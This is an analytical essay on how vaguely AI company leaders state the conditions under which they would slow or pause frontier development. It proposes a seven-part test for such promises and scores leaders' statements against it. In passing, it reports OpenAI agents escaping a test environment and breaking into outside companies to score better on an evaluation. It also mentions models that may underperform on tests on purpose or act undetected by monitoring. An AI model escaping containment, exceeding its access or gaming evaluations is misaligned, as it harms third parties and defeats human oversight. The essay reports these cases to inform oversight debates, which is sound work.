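# Vague future triggers in AI leaders' support for slowdowns

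## What a conditional promise to slow down must specify

Heads of AI companies have often said they would support slowing, pausing or regulating AI development once AI systems become capable enough. Most have not said how capable that is, who would judge, or what their company would then do. Such a promise is more binding when the speaker states the condition and the resulting action precisely.

The speakers lead a small group of firms that build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known of these firms are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. A wider group of developers has published policies on the severe risks of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists twelve companies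 with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Korean firm Naver.

### Pause, slowdown and regulation

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training, testing or release of AI models. A company can, for example, stop training new models while it goes on selling the old ones, or hold back a release while training continues. A slowdown, or pacing, reduces the rate at which models become more capable without stopping progress. The same kind of policy can produce either. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considers government rules on how companies use their computing power. A rule that they spend all of it on serving outside customers would in effect impose a pause, since none would remain for training. The result would be a slowdown if the rule instead required 70 percent for customers and 25 percent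 for openly published safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.

Regulation means rules with the force of law, which need not require a slowdown or a pause. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to be open about their safety policies and to report incidents, but a company can comply and still advance as fast as it can. A leader who favours regulation above some level of capability has therefore not yet favoured slowing down. Asking for the means to slow down is also different from asking for a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy researcher who had talked to many of them as saying "they don't want a pause".

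### The if-then commitment

The most developed form of conditional promise is the if-then commitment, in which a company states what it will do if a model reaches a stated threshold. Bengio and colleagues define such commitments as "conditional protocols that trigger specific responses" when models reach capability thresholds that the developer has set beforehand. In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts the model's use and monitors that use in real time. Companies collect these commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on severe AI risks.

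*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer on such commitments, shows how much detail a single "if" can need. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, uses the example of a model that could coach someone through building a weapon of mass destruction. He specifies that the person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He also specifies what chance of success would count, for instance more than 10 percent.

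In Karnofsky's version of an if-then commitment, the "then" is a set of safeguards, and the company delays only if they aren't ready in time. A company whose safeguards are ready can pass the threshold without slowing down and still keep its promise. This differs from a promise to slow down at a given capability, although the two sound alike in an interview.

An outsider who wants to test either kind of promise needs seven things from it:

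1. The trigger, meaning the event or level of capability that sets off the promised action.
2. The measurement: which test, on which models, and what happens when the result is uncertain.
3. The judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred.
4. Any side conditions, such as rivals doing the same.
5. The promised action, with its size and its deadline.
6. The resumption condition, or what the company must show before paused or slowed work may restart.
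7. The rule for changing the promise.

A trigger is operational when outsiders could agree on whether it has occurred, which requires all of the first three items on the list. Much of the list comes from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). *Coordinated pausing* describes a scheme in which all frontier developers would pause when one of them finds a dangerous capability.

### One promise, filled in

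Suppose the head of an AI company says, "We would support slowing down once systems are powerful enough." No one could show that the speaker had broken this promise as worded. The speaker could always say that systems were not yet powerful enough, or that signing an open letter counted as support.

A conditional promise to slow down must first specify a trigger. Suppose an AI leader promises to slow down "once a model can do software tasks that take a skilled person 400 hours", which is ten working weeks. This trigger still needs a success rate, because every model does some tasks and fails others. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, publishes a measure that includes one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that an AI's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete software tasks that the AI solves with 50 percent probability. "A 50%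 time horizon of 400 hours" is therefore a real threshold. But the leader can still choose the tasks, and can test only the model on sale while the company runs a stronger one internally.

The choice of statistical method also affects the measured horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If that correction carried over to the invented case, a model that scored 320 hours by the old method would score between about 410 and 470 by the new one, which would put it over the line. A systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reading of 400 hours might mean anything from 174 to 920. Long tasks also take a long time to calibrate. Timing one person once on each of forty 400-hour tasks would take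 16,000 hours, roughly eight years of full-time work.

The promise can still use a number, but it has to settle these matters beforehand. The invented company chooses a set of tasks and a method, and fixes both on the day it makes the promise. It agrees to tests every three months on every model it has trained, released or not, and accepts that the central estimate counts, however wide the interval around it. It lets the testers train a model further on the tasks, in case the model has learned to underperform. It sets its threshold, 400 hours, below the level it fears. Karnofsky calls such a margin a buffer, and wants one because tests can only suggest that a danger is near.

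A conditional promise must specify how to treat uncertainty about whether its threshold has been met. There is already a dispute over one of Anthropic's own thresholds, which is, in brief, AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company appears to have crossed it already, while Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" it. Both positions are consistent with METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as about twofold, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.

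A conditional promise must name who decides whether its condition has been met. Otherwise the company will decide, and it has the most to lose from a yes. This matters even when the parties are on good terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, yet thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside judge who cannot publish the grounds for a decision is only a partial remedy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so other outsiders have to take the assessors' word. The invented promise therefore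 gives the final decision to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access much like an employee's, and guarantees publication of the score and its interval within 14 days, whatever else the company withholds.

Even when the trigger is operational, the speaker can still escape the promise by adding "provided that others do the same", which doesn't specify who the others are or what they must do. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause for the case in which a developer outside the commitment is "close to building more capable models than ours". The worry is fair, but "close to" is so vague that the speaker could cite almost any rival's press release as grounds for ending the promise. The invented company instead writes that its promise lapses only if a developer that has not made the same promise releases a model that the same evaluator measures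 at 400 hours or more. It adds that no other side condition applies, so that it cannot later claim there was one.

The promise must also specify what slowing down involves. Alaga and Schuett list four activities that a pausing developer should stop or restrict: developing the model and others like it, deploying them, giving access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. A promise to slow down also needs a baseline, because without one a company could develop AI faster than it does today and still keep the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a signatory of the July statement, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

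Instead of promising to "support slowing down", the invented company promises that within 14 days it will cut the computing power it uses to develop more capable models to a quarter of its average over the previous twelve months. The promise sets a fixed amount because the company could get around a limit set as a share of its total computing power by adding chips. If it quadrupled its chips, a quarter of them would be as many as it had before. The promise exempts safety research only if the company publishes the results. The company might be tempted to relabel ordinary research as safety research, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the two very hard to tell apart. The project's remedy is publication, which removes most of the commercial reason to cheat.

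Without a condition for ending the cut, the company could reverse it within days. Alaga and Schuett describe the thresholds for stopping and restarting as "two sides of the same coin", and think it may make sense to set the second one higher. In the example, the cut lasts at least 90 days and then continues until the evaluator has made 200 attempts to get the model to act undetected by the company's monitoring and has succeeded no more than twice. They concede that whoever decides on resumption will probably need discretion. A fixed count removes some of that discretion, but it leaves out any danger that the 200 attempts do not test.

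The last gap is that the company wrote the promise and can rewrite it. The company promises 180 days' public notice of any change, including a change of evaluator, and accepts that no change takes effect once one of its models has been measured at 200 hours.

Two strangers with the dated text, the evaluator's score and an audit of the company's computing power could now agree on whether the trigger had occurred and whether the company had kept its promise. The seven parts make a promise testable, but a testable promise can still be unwise. For example, 400 hours might be far too late, or software skill might be the wrong thing to measure.

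### Three ways to fail

A promise can fail because nobody can check its trigger. The opening sentence of the example has this problem, and a trigger that was once precise may develop it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that a milestone has arrived, models may have passed more dangerous ones. A LessWrong post, *Retroactive if-then commitments*, imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model showing what looks like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them while development continued. Nobody actually made those promises, and a list written in hindsight will naturally include things that happened. Still, a company and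 its critics could argue for years over whether a model's behaviour "looks like" deception.

A company may also fail to act when everyone can see that the trigger has occurred, and better wording can't prevent that. Alaga and Schuett find that under a purely voluntary scheme, little besides public pressure and whistleblowers would hold a developer to its word, and even under a contract the developer could decide to pay the penalty and carry on. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled past voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks exist. Outsiders can identify a broken promise only if its trigger was checkable, because a company with a vague promise can behave the same way without anyone being able to show that it broke its word.

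Third, the company may rewrite the trigger before or just as it reaches it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects this of any frontier developer whose model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act as if a line had been crossed when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it, and he would rather they honoured the thresholds as written. A company can also revise a trigger in good faith. When the first frameworks were less than a year old, Karnofsky thought that many of their tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

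Whether a revised threshold repairs a promise or evades it depends mostly on when the company makes the change and whether the change tightens or loosens its commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule of the Emirati company G42, which undertakes to pause further development of a model if the required security is not ready, and to add a more advanced threshold with stricter safeguards once a model has reached the present one. That revision adds to the company's duties and leaves the old threshold in force. A company that raises its threshold a month before its next model would have reached it, and adds no new duty, has withdrawn the promise, even if each version of the text was checkable on its own. Readers could detect the withdrawal only by comparing the dated versions.

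## What AI leaders have said about slowing down at a future capability level

Between March 2022 and August 2026, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft's AI division spoke publicly of pausing or slowing AI at some future point, and Anthropic discussed it in a long essay. Most of these statements are a sentence or two long. They differ mainly in the kind of trigger: closeness to human-level AI, a loss of understanding or control, AI that improves itself, or models that are "more capable".

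### Closeness to AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. OpenAI uses the term for "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while many people use it to mean a system that can do every task a person can.

The earliest statement came from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Google DeepMind, in the last episode of the company's podcast series, *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, released on 15 March 2022. The presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," he replied. According to a transcript on the forum LessWrong, *DeepMind: The Podcast*, he had always imagined that near the "gray zone" before AGI "the best thing to do might be to pause". Developers would stop pushing performance, and researchers would analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove things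 about them mathematically to learn their limits. He wanted the world's best mathematicians to take part and had already raised the idea with one of them, Terence Tao.

Earlier in the interview, about ten minutes before Fry asked about pausing, Hassabis said he expected the approach to AGI to "start feeling interesting and strange". He would look out for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, or a problem that the system had chosen for itself. These signposts are more concrete than most that other leaders have offered since, but he gave them as signs of progress towards AGI and never said that seeing one would be grounds for a pause. One reader of the transcript asked how Hassabis could be sure the signposts would appear early enough to leave time for the mathematics before AGI, and why that work should wait for them at all.

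Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out his company's position in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay has three conditional statements about going more slowly or carefully:

- "At some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.
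- Coordination between developers to slow down "at critical junctures" will probably be important.
- If the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifts, again "at some point", OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

Only the last of these commits OpenAI to anything, and it concerns releases. The proposed limit on computing power would restrict only the rate of growth, so a developer could observe it and still use more computing power every year. In the same essay, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, but it didn't propose one.

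The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objects to the timing, comparing OpenAI to an oil firm that plans to behave perfectly on climate change at some indefinite later date but keeps pumping oil in the meantime. It argues that even an honest firm would be tempted to wait for "some final apocalyptic proof" that never comes. The phrase "at some point" is vague enough to leave the timing almost entirely open to interpretation.

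### Loss of understanding or control

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, left Google in 2022 and has run Microsoft's consumer AI business since 2024. In September 2023, when he headed a start-up called Inflection AI, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) quoted him as seeing no "real harm at this stage". Two months later, at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain, he said of a pause in development, "I don't rule it out", and thought that people would have to consider the question very seriously within "the next five years or so". The UK government's summary of the summit's roundtables also mentions greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". Suleyman gave a rough date but named no capability that would trigger a pause, and he expected people only to consider one by then.

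His next statement was much firmer. It came in an interview with Bloomberg, reported on 11 December in *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025). On superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans combined at every task, he said "we won't continue to develop a system" with the potential to "run away from us" until Microsoft could prove that it would remain safe. He added that everybody should agree to this, though he thought the position was new in the industry.

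Suleyman also named three capabilities that would raise the level of risk: setting their own goals, improving their own code, and acting autonomously. He expected AI systems to develop these within five years, or maybe ten. In response, he wanted caution, audits, more government involvement, and public statements from companies about how close they were. He did not say that a system with all three capabilities would count as one that could run away, so the promise to stop is not tied to these warning signs. He also said developers must be able to contain and align a system before releasing it, and he called these requirements "red lines".

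The promise required little of Microsoft when Suleyman made it. A month earlier, he had said that his superintelligence team was still "a good year or two" from producing frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). He has also warned about open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model. On a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he defended those warnings by saying that he "clearly wasn't talking about today's models" and had meant future generations, but he did not specify which ones.

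### Self-improvement

Two companies have tied slowing down to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI was the first, in *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), which raises the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as developers get closer to systems capable of this. OpenAI wrote that research on safety and alignment could help the world decide, but it did not promise to slow down, or say who would decide or which way it would argue.

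OpenAI was firmer in the next sentence, opposing any release of superintelligent systems that their developers cannot "robustly align and control". This limits only release, so a developer could comply while training such systems as fast as it liked. OpenAI also said its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher" than 20 percent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes how much of the company's research Claude now does and says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic wrote, "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for verifying a halt and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition is more specific than anything else in these statements, but it doesn't include a capability level. Anthropic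 acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but the essay specifies none of the three.

### "More capable"

By July 2026, Altman was speaking of a slower pace as a near-term prospect. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports two remarks he made afterwards. On 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". On the podcast *Invest Like the Best* he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society has time to harden itself around "some of these new capability levels".

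The tone within OpenAI changed quickly. When the company released GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised far larger improvements, The Decoder reported.

Press accounts of the Capitol visit differ on what Altman endorsed. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that he supports legislation to slow AI development. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* reports that he supports federal AI legislation but has discussed no specific proposals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* adds that he wanted government to have the tools for pacing and to decide whether to use them. That at least suggests who would judge whether a slowdown is needed, but it also means that nothing in his remarks commits OpenAI to slow down on its own.

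In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments should for now treat frontier models rather like airplanes, with mandatory testing. He thinks a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that stronger measures may then be necessary. He gives no test for when the comparison would hold. The measures he describes are regulatory, so his statement is not one of the promises to slow down.

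### Leaders who refused, or proposed something else

The best-known call for a pause, an open letter from March 2023, had a clearer trigger than any of these statements. It asked all AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that". When an interviewer asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers, he said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Fortune, 2023).

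Hassabis later gave similar reasons for not signing the letter. He thought a halt by the signatories alone would have been useless because the whole world would have had to stop, and nobody could have monitored that. These objections are reasonable, but they apply equally to pausing in his own gray zone, and he did not address them in his podcast answer.

Amodei went further in an essay that preceded *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His company's June statement is consistent with that view only if it is read as expressing hope for a verification system that he doubted anyone could get authoritarian states to accept.

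Other leaders see more danger in holding AI back. According to Axios's summary of proposals from July 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that open models give defenders more tools, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Neither proposal, as summarised, includes a capability level at which development should slow. Nor do the proposals that Hassabis and Amodei published that month, which concern testing models before release. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dismissed the search for reasons to slow down as the manoeuvring of an "anti-AI coalition".

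### The seven-part test

The table shows which of the seven parts of a testable promise each statement addresses. "Partly" means the speaker addressed the part but too loosely for an outsider to check. Under resumption, a general purpose such as giving society time to adapt counts as "No", because it doesn't indicate when the slowdown would end.

| Statement | Trigger | Measurement | Judge | Side conditions | Action | Resumption | Rule for changes |
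|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, March 2022 | Partly | No | No | None stated | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Suleyman, November 2023 | No | No | No | None stated | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Suleyman, December 2025 | Partly | No | No | None stated | Yes | Partly | No |
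| Anthropic, June 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Altman, July 2026 | No | No | Partly | None stated | Partly | No | No |

None of the speakers gave a measurement or a rule for changing the promise, and no trigger was rated above "Partly". Only Suleyman's promise to stop developing a system got a full mark for its action, though he could still start developing a different one. "None stated" means that a speaker attached no side conditions to the promise, which makes it stricter as written, but none of these speakers ruled such conditions out.

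AI leaders' descriptions of when to slow down did not become more exact as the systems improved. In 2022, Hassabis was talking about something he thought was a decade or two away, yet he gave more signs to watch for than Altman did in 2026, a week after agents from Altman's company had broken into other companies' systems.

### Has the level arrived?

The evidence is best for self-improvement, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does.

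As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they got about four times as much done with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

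Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. The average speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

A more open-ended experiment concerned whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

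Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model won 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. The models have become useful for catching researchers' mistakes but are still well behind researchers who are doing well. Anthropic said of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

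OpenAI's account is similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were logging 3.1 days of running time for every day of human labour in the research organisation, though an agent can run for a long time without achieving much. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

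A second report followed on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its estimates, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), cover tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

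In the report, AI agents had a success rate of 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

The trigger in OpenAI's November 2025 statement is most naturally read as getting "closer" to recursive self-improvement, since that is the word OpenAI used. On that reading it has plainly occurred, because success rates on the harder tasks nearly tripled in seven months. It has not occurred if the trigger is the existence of a system that can improve itself without people. But all that was supposed to follow was a better-informed global decision, and nobody can check whether OpenAI has kept its side of that, whereas the dispute over Anthropic's written threshold is about a number.

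The condition in Anthropic's June statement is that verification systems exist and that rivals use them, so it requires no such evidence. The systems did not exist when Anthropic wrote the statement, and without them the condition would be unmet even if Claude could do all of the company's research.

Some of the signposts Hassabis gave for his gray zone have now been passed. In late July 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had made research leaps on ten major open problems in mathematics, Axios reported. It is hard to see how a system could do that without an original idea, though whether a mathematical result counts as "a new theory in science" is a matter of judgment. The last signpost, a system that comes up with its own problem, looks less certain, because people still set the direction in both companies' accounts. Hassabis said in May that humanity stood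 in the "foothills of the singularity" (a point of runaway technological change) and that AGI could be four years away or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That sounds similar to the gray zone, but he has not equated the two, and his July proposal was for a body to test models before release.

In December 2025, Suleyman saw no indication that AI systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and broken into other companies to score better on an evaluation, which is autonomous action by any ordinary standard. But they were still pursuing a goal people had given them, and Claude's work on Anthropic's code, though extensive, happens under human direction. So of his three capabilities, autonomy had clearly appeared and the other two had appeared at most in part. Suleyman's promise concerned a system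 with the potential to "run away from us", and OpenAI's had just done so briefly, but he could promise only for Microsoft.

Altman's July phrase "As the models get more capable" sets no capability level at which pacing should begin, and models have become more capable every year since OpenAI began. His White House meetings that week were mainly to preview Astra, the most powerful model the company had yet built. Five weeks later, in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". People can quote his July wording in support of pacing now, with the next model, or with the one after.

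## Arguments for and against leaving the trigger open

A company that says "at some point" instead of naming a capability level may be avoiding a commitment, but it may also have good reasons. Nobody knows exactly which capabilities will be dangerous, today's tests may measure the wrong thing, and a pause that comes too early may achieve little.

### Reasons to leave it open

AI developers do not know what their next models will be able to do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.7 on OpenAI's test. Pachocki adds, "I don't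 know what those capabilities will be", and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. Karnofsky accepts a similar point about if-then commitments, that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing. Yudkowsky (2017), who firmly opposes waiting, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the first impressive feats AI achieves tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need real progress towards AGI to beat the world chess champion. When Deep Blue did it in 1997, with techniques that hardly applied to anything else, they learned mainly that chess was easier than it looked. A company that had promised in 1990 to slow down when a computer beat the champion would have had to do so in 1997, even though the win showed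 little progress towards AGI.

Perplexity may have the same weakness. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He thinks that loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity, has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them:

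- Loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training, called reinforcement learning.
- Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test.
- A limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of overall capability. Its o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any shared limit than they are.

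Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki concludes that developers should leave the limit unstated. Kaplan wants several measures instead of one, and Pachocki wants a limit based on "perplexity and other measurements".

The third reason is that the value of a pause depends on when it happens. Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023. He thought the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?", and there was no good answer then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to work on their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two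 of work on them, before models reach critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

A serious argument for leaving the trigger open is that nobody in 2023 could have said exactly when a pause would be most useful. As models improve, researchers can learn more from studying them, but less time remains before the danger, so the best moment lies somewhere in between.

But in 2023 the argument included no way to recognise that moment. Amodei names what convinced him only after the fact: the faster progress since about the summer of 2026, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. There was probably also work to do earlier. In 2017 Yudkowsky answered a similar claim by pointing to three published research agendas, one of which Amodei co-wrote. The agendas don't prove that a pause would have helped with that research, but some uses of extra time, such as passing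 laws or training outside evaluators, never depended on how capable the models were. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

### Why waiting for a sign may fail

Yudkowsky was writing about researchers who wanted to put off work on alignment until AGI was closer. His argument applies equally to leaders who want to put off slowing down.

He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. People checked whether others were alarmed, but the others were also trying to look calm.

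A fire alarm solves this problem by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". People will be able to respond to each advance by saying that the task was easier than they had thought, and the chess example shows that they are sometimes right.

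The public also cannot rely on experts to see the moment coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

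Forecasts from November 2026 support the claim that the signs remain open to dispute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Eleven days later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate what AI does in real work. He found that, for tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times those recorded in OpenAI's own research and 41 times those in Google's.

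The July incident is a partial counterexample, since it moved at least one leader to act. But Amodei also explains that others could easily dismiss it because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and it happened at a single company.

Ambiguous evidence matters more when the company interpreting it would lose revenue, and perhaps its lead, by concluding that the trigger had been met. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. In such a case, a company can choose the convenient interpretation in good faith. Anthropic has already had trouble with ambiguity in its own thresholds.

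People also get used to each new level of AI capability. Yudkowsky noticed that leading researchers would believe AGI was near only once their own work stopped feeling difficult. That never happens, because companies pay researchers to do whatever is still hard, even when a graduate student can do in a week what a whole field could barely do five years earlier. He had seen something similar among donors to his institute. Those who planned to give "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later. *Retroactive if-then commitments* describes hypothetical triggers for a pause that could have been set in 2020. Models have since met or nearly met them without a pause, which suggests that AI developers also tend to keep putting off action.

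One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood, so a "semi-arbitrary" advance might serve as an alarm if people had practised responding to it. Yudkowsky doubts that people could agree on which advance to choose. But a single company doesn't need that agreement. If it publishes an operational trigger, outsiders can check whether the trigger has occurred without first agreeing on how close AGI is.

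### If-then commitments as a middle course

Karnofsky proposes writing such triggers now, for particular dangers, and expecting to revise them. He calls the triggering capability a tripwire. Much of the appeal is that people who disagree about timing can accept the same text, since those who think the capability is near can expect safeguards soon and those who think it will never arrive can expect little more than testing. The commitment also gives a company a reason to prepare, because the company must have the safeguards ready by the time its models reach the tripwire. In a December follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) sketched candidate tripwires for a wider range of dangers.

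It is hard to test whether a model has reached a tripwire. If the concern is that a model might coach a novice through making a biological weapon, the ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they succeeded more often than a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, because a success would produce a real weapon. Researchers could have novices work with a harmless substitute in a laboratory, but this is slow and expensive. Most companies instead ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than the real task, so a model that fails is probably far from the tripwire, but once a model passes, the company can't tell from the questions whether it has reached the tripwire.

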